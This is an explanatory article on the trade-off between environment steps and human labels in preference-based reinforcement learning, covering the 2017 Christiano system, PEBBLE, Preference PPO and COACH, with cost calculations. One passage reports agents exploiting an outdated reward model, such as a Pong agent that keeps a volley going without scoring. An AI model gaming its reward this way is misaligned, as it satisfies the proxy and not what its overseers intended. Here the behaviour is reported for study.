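# Sample efficiency and feedback efficiency in reinforcement learning from human preferences

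## The two costs of learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, which leads to a new state. One action and the resulting state make up an environment step. In the standard setting, the environment also returns a number, called the reward, after every step. The agent adjusts its policy, the rule that chooses its actions, to collect as much reward as it can over time.

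This assumes that someone can write down the reward. In a video game, the score often works as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward for that task would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

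Preference-based reinforcement learning uses human judgments in place of a reward formula. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, and a program infers a reward that would explain many such answers. Many researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use that term more broadly to include ratings, corrections and advice in words as well.

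An agent that learns from human preferences needs both steps in its environment and answers from people. Methods differ in how many of each they use, and a method that uses few of one can still use more of the other than it needs to.

### The loop

Most current methods follow the cycle that Christiano and colleagues set up in 2017. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes the 2017 system as the first to represent the inferred reward with a deep neural network. The agent acts with its current policy, producing a record of states and actions. The program cuts short segments from that record, pairs them, and asks a person to compare some of the pairs. Each request is a preference query, and the person's answer is a label. The program then fits a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for a state and action, to the labels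 it has so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those predictions as if they had come from the environment, and the changed policy produces new behaviour to ask about.

In the 2017 system, these processes ran at the same time, so the agent did not wait for an answer. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The person could also call a pair equal or decline to compare it.

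The reward model makes steps and labels separate quantities. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, and deep learning systems can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could score by hand. The reward model supplies those rewards, so the person has to answer only enough queries to keep its predictions accurate. Christiano and colleagues report that their agents learned from feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

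That percentage is easy to misread because it depends on how many steps the agent takes as well as how many labels the person gives. Suppose that each query shows two segments of 50 steps. Then 700 labels cover at most 70,000 steps, which is 0.7% of a run of 10 million steps and 7% of a run of 1 million. The person does the same work in both cases.

### From an answer to a reward

To get from answers to rewards, the program needs an assumption about how a person's choice depends on them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write R(σ) for the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of a segment σ. The probability that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

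P(1 ≻ 2) = exp R(σ₁) / [exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp[R(σ₂) − R(σ₁)])

The right-hand form shows that only the difference between the two sums matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

For example, the reward model might predict rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the three steps of segment 1, which add up to 2.0, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three steps of segment 2, which add up to 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

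Training adjusts the network so that such predictions fit the labels, by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1) ]

Here (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose segment 1, (0, 1) if they chose segment 2, and (½, ½) for a tie. In the example, the loss on the pair is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chooses segment 1, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if they choose segment 2. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference in sums equals the gap between the answer and the prediction, which is 0.27 for segment 1 and 0.73 for segment 2. A query whose answer the model predicts with near certainty therefore usually changes the model very little. For this reason, many methods train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which their predictions disagree.

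People also sometimes choose the wrong clip, even when the other is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, the 0.73 in the example becomes 0.71, and no predicted probability can exceed 0.95.

A preference label carries little information. It indicates which of two clips should have the higher total reward, but not which steps made that clip better. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this makes reward models trained on pairwise comparisons prone to attribute reward to the wrong feature of the behaviour. It also helps explain why training even simple simulated robots takes hundreds or thousands of labels.

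### Old experience under a changing reward

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do the last part of the loop, the training of the policy, but the choice has a large effect on the number of steps. On-policy algorithms update the policy only from experience that the current policy has just gathered, and then discard it. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) work this way. Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a store, the replay buffer, and go on learning from it, including from steps that a much earlier policy took. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the usual choice in this literature. On-policy training tends to be more stable and off-policy training needs less data, since one stored step can serve in many updates. (Abdelkareem and colleagues call the two groups "online" and "offline", which invites confusion: elsewhere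 "offline" usually means learning from a fixed set of data with no new experience at all.)

A replay buffer works well as long as the reward stays the same. SAC stores each step as a state, an action, the next state and a reward. It also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow in the long run if the agent takes action a in state s. Training shrinks the squared gap between this estimate, Q(s, a), and a target

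r + γ V(s′)

where r is the stored reward, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that early in training the reward model gave a robot's forward lunge a reward of 0.9. As more labels come in, the person keeps preferring steadier clips, and the updated model gives the same lunge −0.2. The buffer still holds 0.9, so the critic keeps learning a high value for the lunge from an outdated reward, while newer steps in the same buffer carry rewards from the updated model. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, explain that SAC needs few steps because it reuses old experience, and that this reuse also makes it unstable when the reward changes.

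On-policy algorithms avoid this problem by discarding old steps. Christiano and colleagues chose TRPO and A2C because they wanted algorithms that could tolerate a changing reward. PEBBLE keeps old steps in a replay buffer and recomputes their rewards whenever the reward model changes, which is called relabelling.

### Counting steps and labels

Sample efficiency is how few environment steps a method needs to reach a given level of performance on a task, and feedback efficiency is how few labels it needs. The level might be 90% of what the same reinforcement learning algorithm achieves when it trains directly on the task's true reward (the true-reward baseline). Experimenters can check whether a method has reached that level because they mostly use tasks whose true reward they know and hide from the agent. Often they also replace the human labeler with a simulated teacher, a program that answers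 each query from the true reward.

The number of steps a method needs to reach the chosen performance level can depend on how many labels it gets. With more labels, its reward model becomes accurate sooner, so the policy may need fewer steps, though a method with fewer labels may still reach the level more slowly. The pairs of step and label counts that are just enough to reach the level form a curve for each method. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) plots performance against steps for several amounts of feedback. A horizontal line at the chosen level crosses each learning curve that reaches it, and each crossing gives one such pair.

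With too few labels, the reward model stays wrong, and the policy will not reach the target however many more steps it trains for. With very many labels, the learner should need about as many steps as it would with the true reward. This is only approximate, because in some of the 2017 experiments agents trained on a learned reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

If one method's curve lies below another's everywhere, that method is more efficient in both labels and steps. If the curves cross, or if the only published results are one point per method and one method used more labels while the other used more steps, the results don't show which method is better overall.

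Theory also gives a reason to count steps and queries separately, since the bounds on them can grow at different rates. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe an algorithm called PEPS with separate guarantees for each. In an environment with |S| states, |A| actions and h steps per episode, the main term in the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best possible policy grows as h²|S|²|A|/ε², and the number of queries grows as h|S|²|A|/ε². (Both leave out logarithmic factors, and the step bound has a further term that matters less as ε shrinks.) Halving the permitted error multiplies both by four, but doubling the length of the episodes multiplies the main step term by four and the queries only by two. These are upper bounds for small, enumerable environments, so they can't be used to predict how many steps or queries a simulated robot would need.

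The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction. Christiano and colleagues use "sample-complexity improvements" to mean fewer labels. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses "sample complexity" for human feedback. *UBP2* (2026) uses "feedback sample efficiency" and treats the burden of environment interaction as a separate problem. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses a clearer term, "query complexity".

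Step and label counts can also be incomplete. Some methods start from stored transitions, human demonstrations, or a reward model trained on similar tasks, and their counts can omit the steps or labels used to produce these. *UBP2* starts without any such data or model, so its counts are complete.

### Putting a price on both

Prices make different step-label pairs comparable:

total cost = (price per step × steps) + (price per label × labels)

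Suppose two hypothetical methods, A and B, reach the same performance. A needs 700 labels and 10 million steps, while B needs 1,400 labels and 1 million steps. Contractors in the 2017 experiments averaged three to five seconds per query. At 4 seconds per label and $15 an hour, each label costs about 1.7 cents, so the labels cost $11.67 for A and $23.33 for B.

B therefore costs $11.67 more in labels but uses 9 million fewer steps. Its total cost is lower than A's only if each step costs more than about $0.0000013, which is $11.67 divided by 9 million.

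| Setting | Price per step | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator | $0.0000005 | $16.67 | $23.83 |
| Break-even | $0.0000013 | about $24.6 | about $24.6 |
| Robot at $5 an hour, 10 steps a second | $0.00014 | $1,401 | $162 |

The simulator price in the table is based on Christiano and colleagues, who put the computing cost of a 50-million-step Atari run at about $25, or half a millionth of a dollar per step, including training. The robot is hypothetical, but the conclusion does not depend much on the details. At ten steps a second, A would be the better choice only if the robot cost less than five cents an hour to run. Method A would also take 278 hours of robot time, compared with 28 for B.

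For the same Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They argued that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. The figures support this for the Atari runs, where even free labels would have cut the total cost by about 60%. But the conclusion depends on 2017 prices and the use of a simulator, and would not carry over to expert labellers or to hardware.

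The formula treats all labels as equivalent, which is only roughly true. In the 2017 experiments, judgment time grew in proportion to clip length once clips were long enough, but people needed extra time to work out what was happening in very short clips. Longer clips were more useful per query but less useful per frame. Two papers that both report 1,000 labels may therefore have used quite different amounts of human time.

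### When one cost drives the other

The two counts can vary independently, but the design of an experiment can link them, so that a method that needs many steps also needs many labels.

A query schedule can tie the number of labels to the number of steps. In the PEBBLE experiments on simulated locomotion, the program sent out a batch of queries every 20,000 steps. On two of the tasks, with a budget of 1,400 labels, each batch held 140 queries, or 7 labels for every 1,000 steps. At 1.7 cents a label, labelling adds about $0.00012 to each step, more than two hundred times the price of the step itself in the cheap simulator. While such a schedule runs, a learner that needs twice the steps also uses twice the labels. Lee and colleagues write more generally that the poor sample efficiency of the on-policy methods of 2017 "leads to poor feedback-efficiency".

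The schedule ends after roughly 200,000 steps, when ten batches of 140 labels have exhausted the budget. The agent can then keep training against the finished reward model indefinitely without another label. Other schedules tie the number of labels less closely to the number of steps. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues reduced the labelling rate as training went on, in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000) after T steps. Without a cap on labels, doubling a run from 10 to 20 million steps under such a schedule would add only about a third to the total number of labels. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates interaction from feedback altogether, so that the same trajectories can be used to learn many different rewards.

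The two costs are tied much more closely when a person has to be present while the agent acts. In several earlier methods, the agent learned only during episodes in which a trainer was giving feedback. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises learning policies directly from human feedback because it often assumes near-constant supervision. Under such supervision, every step adds to the wages, however many labels the person gives. At ten steps a second and $15 an hour, wages would come to $417 for the 1 million steps of method B and $4,167 for the 10 million of method A. By contrast, answering method B's 1,400 queries from recorded clips takes about an hour and a half. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the agent does not wait for the person and the person need not be there continuously, which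 they regard as key to making the approach practical.

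## The 2017 experiments with TRPO: few labels, many simulated steps

Christiano and colleagues designed their 2017 system so that no trainer had to watch while the agent practised, on the premise that simulated steps are often far easier to obtain than human attention. Their runs used hundreds or thousands of labels and millions of steps, and were the first large example of a method that needed little human feedback but a lot of simulated experience.

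### Many uses for a label, one for a step

The reward model takes the trainer's place for most of a run, and it can be trained on the same label many times. On the Atari games, it typically trained on one label for every ten steps the agent took, or about 5 million label uses over a run of 50 million steps. With 5,500 labels in total, each would have been used about 900 times on average.

Simulated steps were kept for a much shorter time than labels. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used TRPO, which improves a policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy gathers a batch of experience in the simulator, and the reward model scores every step. TRPO then estimates whether each action led to more reward than the policy usually collects from that state, and makes the better-than-usual actions more likely. A constraint called the trust region limits how far the action probabilities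 can move in one round, because the estimates are reliable only for policies close to the one that gathered the data. TRPO then discards the batch and gathers a new one for the next round.

TRPO uses a lot of simulation, but Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could cope with a changing reward. Ho and Ermon had already used TRPO to train policies against a changing reward in 2016, for imitation learning. Christiano and colleagues report no runs with an off-policy algorithm, so their experiments show that TRPO was good enough, but not that an algorithm with a replay buffer would have failed.

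TRPO still needed one adjustment, an entropy bonus, which is a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. As a policy improves, it tends to settle on a narrow range of actions. If the reward model then changes, the policy may rarely try the actions that now score best. The researchers set the bonus to 0.01 on every robotics task except one, where they used 0.001. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The labels don't determine the mean, because adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes the totals of two equal-length segments by the same amount and leaves the predicted preference unchanged.

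### Eight simulated robots

The robotics tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Two involve balancing a pendulum or a double pendulum, and a third, Reacher, involves moving the tip of a robot arm to a target. In the other five (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant), a simulated body has to move.

The standard versions of these tasks contain some information about the goal. For instance, an episode may end when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn something about the task from that without any labels. Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent could discover only through the labels. They also dropped the usual penalty on large joint forces, since a person watching a clip can't see them. With these changes, the label counts more accurately reflect how much feedback the agent needs, but the scores can't be compared directly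 with scores on the standard tasks.

A simulated teacher answered 350, 700 or 1,400 queries per run, and each curve averages five runs. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the true-reward baseline on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable and varied more from run to run. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than the baseline.

That last result surprised the researchers. They suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from than the true one because the reward model gives positive rewards to any behaviour that is usually followed by good results. An agent then gets some credit for the early stages of a movement instead of having to wait for the payoff. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add two other possible explanations, small changes in the relative scale of the rewards and the entropy bonus. Either could have helped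 the agent without the reward itself being better, so the result is weak evidence that learned rewards are better than true ones.

The baseline also limits what these curves can show about steps, because it used a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on the true reward and needed many steps itself. An agent that nearly matches it has lost little by learning from labels, but may still need far more steps than an agent that reuses old experience.

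People answered 700 queries per task, which is about 47 minutes of work at four seconds a query. Most labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks beyond a short set of instructions. One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah for lack of time. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. Some of that variation may be chance, because each task had only one run with human labels.

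On Ant, a four-legged robot, the human labels did much better than the simulated ones. Labelers were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright and to use its speed only as a tie-breaker, so they were judging a different goal rather than judging the same one more accurately. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The Ant comparison therefore partly measures the quality of the instructions, which neither the label count nor the step count includes.

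### An hour of labelling and 70 hours of practice

The researchers also taught behaviours they had no reward formula for. They taught the Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright, using 900 queries and less than an hour of human time. The Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg with 800 queries, also in under an hour. The researchers answered the queries themselves and judged the results by eye.

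According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience, simulated much faster than real time. The robotics segments lasted 1.5 seconds and covered 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task. At those rates, 70 hours is about 2.5 to 10 million steps, or roughly 2,800 to 11,000 per label.

The same OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one learned from human labels.

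These figures roughly support the claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, though the backflip seems to slightly exceed 1%. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips contain 45 minutes of footage, which is 1.1% of 70 hours. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of a 50-million-step run. Christiano and colleagues' abstract on the conference's website gives a much lower figure, about 0.1%, which fits neither run.

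### Atari games

The same approach was less successful on seven Atari games, where the reward model worked from screen images. The researchers blanked out the on-screen score so that the agent couldn't read its reward there. They replaced TRPO with A2C, another on-policy algorithm, and trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Human labellers answered 5,500 queries per game, which took roughly five hours.

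When the labels were simulated, 3,300 were enough for the agent to match or come close to the true-reward baseline on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, it ended up near the baseline but needed more steps to get there. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, it improved substantially but never matched the baseline.

Agents trained on human labels usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. The game gives points for passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages by random exploration, while the labellers tended to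 reward any progress towards passing one.

The researchers also trained an agent to drive level with the other cars in Enduro, using about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames. The standard Atari runs used many more frames, but their goal was a high score rather than one recognisable behaviour, so the two step counts shouldn't be compared.

### When to ask, and about what

Early labels are useful because the agent needs a sensible reward to begin learning. But its behaviour changes as it learns, and the reward model needs labels on the new behaviour too. So on the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the labels from an untrained policy and spread the rest over the run at a decreasing rate, proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000).

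Adding up this rate gives the number of labels at any point in a run. For 700 labels and a hypothetical run of 10 million steps, it is

labels after T steps = 175 + 525 × ln(1 + T / 2,000,000) / ln 6

where the 175 are the labels from the untrained policy, and ln 6 makes the total come out at 700 after 10 million steps.

| Steps so far | Labels so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | 175 |
| 2 million | 378 |
| 5 million | 542 |
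| 10 million | 700 |

More than half of the labels come in the first fifth of the agent's steps, and only 158 come in the second half of the run. If the policy needs a long time to perfect its movements late in training, it therefore uses many steps but few labels. A learner that is slow at the start uses more labels over the same number of steps.

The Atari schedule was similar. It began with 500 comparisons from an untrained policy, and by the end of the run the labelling rate had dropped to about a tenth of its initial value. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 were no longer used for training. Those labels had taken labellers' time and the early reward model had needed them, but they did not contribute to the final one.

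Other software follows the same pattern. The documentation for *imitation*, an open-source library for learning rewards and policies from people, includes a small example that schedules 20 comparisons, followed by 51, 41, 34, 29 and 25 in later rounds. An example in *rl-teacher*, a public implementation of the 2017 system, pauses the agent until a person has answered the first 175 queries. After that, if the user sets no limit on labels, the program requests a new one every few seconds. Because this schedule depends on elapsed time, the agent would take more steps between labels on a faster computer, and the same method would appear to need fewer labels per step.

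Human labellers can't keep exactly to a schedule. One contractor strayed from the schedule on Hopper, and the agent's progress was irregular. On Atari, the researchers suspected that uneven labelling had concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation, which might partly explain why human labels were sometimes less useful than simulated ones.

The researchers chose queries using an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. They drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most, measured by the variance of their predictions. Suppose the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the first clip of one pair, and 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70 for another. The variance is about 0.11 for the first pair and 0.0003 for the second, so the first goes to the labeller. According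 to the conference version of the paper, the candidates came from the agent's latest behaviour.

On some tasks, the agent did better when the program picked pairs at random than when it used this rule. Disagreement between the models indicates uncertainty about an answer, but the answer may make little difference to what the agent should do next. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and say it would be better to choose queries by the expected value of their information, which they left to future work.

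### Removing one part at a time

The researchers removed or changed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. In separate variants, they chose queries at random, used a single reward model instead of the ensemble, weakened the protection against overfitting, used single frames instead of clips, used numerical scores instead of comparisons, and used only labels collected at the start of training. They averaged five runs with 700 simulated labels each for every robotics variant, and three runs with 5,500 labels each for most Atari variants.

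The last of these variants is the most relevant to the number of labels and simulated steps that training needs. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the labels before training worked badly, although it would let the agent take any number of steps afterwards without further human input. An untrained robot mostly flails and falls over, so labels on its behaviour help the reward model distinguish one kind of flailing from another. When the policy improves and reaches new states, the model's reward estimates there are guesses, and the policy learns to seek out whatever the model has overrated.

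On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and it kept the same volley going indefinitely. The agent did well on the learned reward, which captured only part of the game, so more steps would not have fixed the problem. The number of labels can stay small as the number of steps grows, but some labels must come late enough to cover what the agent has learned to do.

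Label counts should be reported with clip length, because clip length affects how many labels an agent needs. In a test run only on the robotics tasks, agents did much worse when the simulated teacher compared single frames instead of clips, and matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. Very short clips would not have saved much human time either, because in early trials, cutting clips to less than one or two seconds hardly reduced the time people took to judge them. The researchers therefore tried to choose a clip length that saved both human time and labels.

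Comparisons also did much better than scores on the robotics tasks, even though the simulated teacher's scores were the exact total reward of each segment and so contained more information than a choice between two clips. The rewards varied widely in size, which made the scores hard for the network to predict. With comparisons, it only had to predict which segment had the higher total. On Atari, where the researchers reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

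### Are further savings in labels worthwhile?

In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues base their argument about diminishing returns on the Atari estimate of $25 for computing and $36 for labour. The computing figure is about a day's rent of a virtual machine that cost $700 a month, and the labour figure is based on five hours of work for 5,000 labels.

At these prices, halving the labels without any loss of performance would save $18 out of $61, or 30%. Halving the steps would save 20%. Labels are the larger cost, but neither dominates.

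Other prices lead to quite different conclusions. The table keeps the five hours of labelling from the Atari estimate and changes one price at a time. The last three rows are hypothetical.

| Setting | Labour | Computing or simulation | Saved by halving labels | Saved by halving steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 estimate | $36 | $25 | 30% | 20% |
| Expert labeller at $100 an hour | $500 | $25 | 48% | 2% |
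| Computing at a tenth of the price | $36 | $2.50 | 47% | 3% |
| Simulator at ten times the price | $36 | $250 | 6% | 44% |

The argument for diminishing returns therefore holds only while labour is cheap relative to computing. It fails for expert labellers, or if computing becomes much cheaper while wages stay the same. An expensive simulator strengthens the argument, but then the number of simulated steps is the problem to solve.

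The number of labels can also grow. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports 60,000 labels for training a language model to summarise text. Even at the Atari pace of 3.6 seconds per label, which is surely too fast for reading summaries, the labelling would take 60 hours and cost about $435 at the minimum wage. Computing costs also differ for a language model, so the Atari estimate doesn't show whether labelling would be the larger cost there, and it isn't a reason to stop trying to use fewer labels.

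DeepMind (2017) listed reducing human feedback among the things to explore next, and OpenAI said it would keep working on this. The conference version of the paper contains neither the cost estimate nor the conclusion about diminishing returns.

The backflip shows that experience could cost much more than labels if a physical robot had to gather it. At the minimum wage, less than an hour of labelling costs at most $7.25. A robot would need almost three days of uninterrupted running to gather the same 70 hours of experience, and this would cost more than the labels unless the robot cost about ten cents an hour or less to run.

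## Preference PPO: how an on-policy learner can waste labels

Christiano and colleagues considered the amounts of practice and labelling separately. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues argued that more practice requires more labelling, because an on-policy algorithm needs many steps and therefore many labels. For comparison with PEBBLE, they rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm than TRPO or A2C, and called it Preference PPO. Its settings show how and when extra steps lead to extra labels.

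### What the learner keeps and what it discards

Preference PPO learns its reward much as the 2017 system did. PPO then improves the policy in rounds, as TRPO does, but limits each change in a simpler way. For every step in a batch, it computes the ratio ρ between the probability that the updated policy gives the action and the probability that the old policy gave it. It then maximises the average of

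min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A]

Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the value used in the PEBBLE experiments, the objective stops increasing once a good action is 20% more likely than it was under the old policy. Like TRPO, PPO then discards the batch.

*B-Pref*, a benchmark study by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), gives the full procedure. The preference dataset holds the labelled pairs of segments, and the experience buffer holds the steps from which the policy learns. Because Preference PPO is on-policy, it empties the experience buffer at the end of each round. It keeps every label in the preference dataset, so the reward model can continue training on even the first label until the end of the run.

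Preference PPO discards experience that could still change the policy once the reward model improves. Suppose that a four-legged robot took some long strides early in training and then settled into a shuffle, and that the reward model is now trained on new labels that favor long strides. An off-policy learner that relabels its buffer gives those early strides a higher reward, and its critic learns to assign long strides a higher value. Preference PPO no longer has that data, so it can use what the new labels show about long strides only when its current policy happens to take a longer stride again.

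How often that happens depends on how random the policy still is. Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus to TRPO for this reason, but Lee and colleagues set the bonus to zero in Preference PPO. This may have made their baseline slower to respond to a changed reward than Christiano and colleagues' original system.

The B-Pref pseudocode draws new queries from the same buffer that an on-policy learner has just emptied. A working program must therefore keep some segments elsewhere for labelling, but the pseudocode doesn't show how. The age of those segments would affect which behaviour the labels describe.

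### Eight thousand steps at a time

On the Quadruped task, Preference PPO ran 16 copies of a simulated four-legged robot for 500 steps each, or 8,000 steps per batch. In the B-Pref experiments, Lee and colleagues used the same batch size and, with a budget of 2,000 labels, collected 200 labels every four batches (32,000 steps). PEBBLE received labels at almost the same rate, 200 every 30,000 steps.

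The table shows how much experience the on-policy and off-policy learners can each use after a labelling session if both follow the 32,000-step schedule and the off-policy learner stores every step.

| Steps so far | Labels so far | New steps Preference PPO must gather before its next update | Stored steps an off-policy learner can relabel at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 200 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
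| 160,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| 320,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 320,000 |

The off-policy learner can change its policy in response to new labels without taking another environment step. Preference PPO must first gather 8,000 steps, and it learns only from those steps in that round. By the last session, the off-policy learner has 40 times as much experience to learn from.

The factor of 40 overstates the practical advantage. Many of the stored steps come from poor early policies, in states that the agent no longer visits, so relabelling them may not help much. But even a modest gain per label adds up if it recurs after every session.

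### From extra steps to extra labels

Discarding experience costs steps directly. Whether it also costs labels depends on how the experiment collects them.

The simplest link between steps and labels is a schedule that requests labels at fixed step intervals, as PEBBLE's does. At 200 labels per 32,000 steps, each PPO batch would require 50 labels, and a run of 3 million steps would use 18,750 without a cap. Many of those labels would be nearly redundant because PPO changes the policy only slightly between batches, so people would keep judging similar behaviour.

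Labels can also go to waste at the start of training, when the agent's movements are mostly incoherent and, as Lee and colleagues point out, people would find its clips hard to compare. An off-policy agent starts out just as badly but improves in fewer steps. Suppose an off-policy learner needs 50,000 steps to produce coherent movement and an on-policy learner needs 200,000. On the schedule above, the first would use about 310 labels before reaching that point and the second 1,250, well over half of a 2,000-label budget.

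One remedy is to let the agent explore before collecting any labels. This helped Preference PPO on two of three locomotion tasks, which suggests that it had been wasting early labels. Preference PPO still benefits less from exploration than an off-policy learner, because it keeps the resulting policy but discards the exploratory steps, which an off-policy learner can relabel and use to learn the task.

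A cap on labels limits the total, but a slower learner then spends more of its training without new ones. In the B-Pref experiments, Preference PPO's 2,000 labels run out after about 320,000 steps, or 40 batches. In a hypothetical run of 4 million steps, they would cover only the first 8% of training. PEBBLE's labels run out at about 300,000 steps, which would be 30% of a hypothetical 1-million-step run. Once the labels run out, the existing ones are still correct, but they cover less and less of what the robot does.

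An uncapped schedule thus collects too many labels for a slow learner, and a capped one can use up the labels too early. Both problems arise partly because the schedule is based on steps rather than the learner's progress.

### Feedback that depends on the current policy

Some methods have no preference dataset at all. In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), a person watches the agent act and gives positive or negative signals, and each signal changes the policy directly. The update is

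change in θ = α f ∇ log π(a|s)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is a learning rate and f is the person's signal. The gradient term points in the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, so praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. This is an ordinary policy-gradient update, with the person's signal in place of the advantage.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) designed COACH around a finding about how people teach. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells of a grid. In the first two episodes, depending on the group, the scripted dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, took a legal detour, or took the best path. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each move on a scale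 from −50 to 50.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the first move of the detour |
|---|---|
| Through the forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| Detour | −18.3 |
| Best path | −10.8 |

People praised the move when it was an improvement and criticised it when it wasn't. The first group differed reliably from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other.

The advantage behaves the same way. Suppose three actions in some state lead to long-run rewards of 1, 2 and 3. An agent that nearly always takes the first action can expect about 1, so the second action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent nearly always takes the third action, it can expect about 3, and the second action's advantage is about −1. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will praise the second action early on and discourage it later.

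A stored signal of this kind can therefore become wrong. A preference label compares two recorded clips, so in principle it stays correct however much the policy changes, as long as the labeller's standards stay the same. This lets Preference PPO reuse its labels, whereas COACH has to use each signal while it still applies to the current policy.

COACH lets a signal affect earlier actions by applying it to a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace. MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With the setting for ordinary signals, an action's share of the credit halved about every half second. With the setting for especially strong praise, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the praise applied to actions from the whole training session.

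The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each, or at most about 3,600 steps, with a person present throughout. On-policy learning from human signals therefore does not always need many environment steps or much human time. But the conditions were easy, because the robot had five actions, the researchers had built its visual features around the two objects in the tasks, and one of the researchers trained it. At the same speed, a task that needed 1 million steps would require the trainer to watch for about nine hours, which is why Lee and colleagues consider such methods hard to scale.

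COACH can also behave sub-optimally even when no feedback signal is reused. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found this problem under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage-like kind COACH was designed for. They proposed an episodic variant and proved that it converges for all three.

### Storing and replaying the signals

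An older method, TAMER, avoids the storage problem by assuming that a person's rating of an action doesn't depend on the current policy. It fits a model to all the ratings so far and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Its successor, Deep TAMER, adds a replay buffer of past feedback so that later updates can reuse old ratings (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*).

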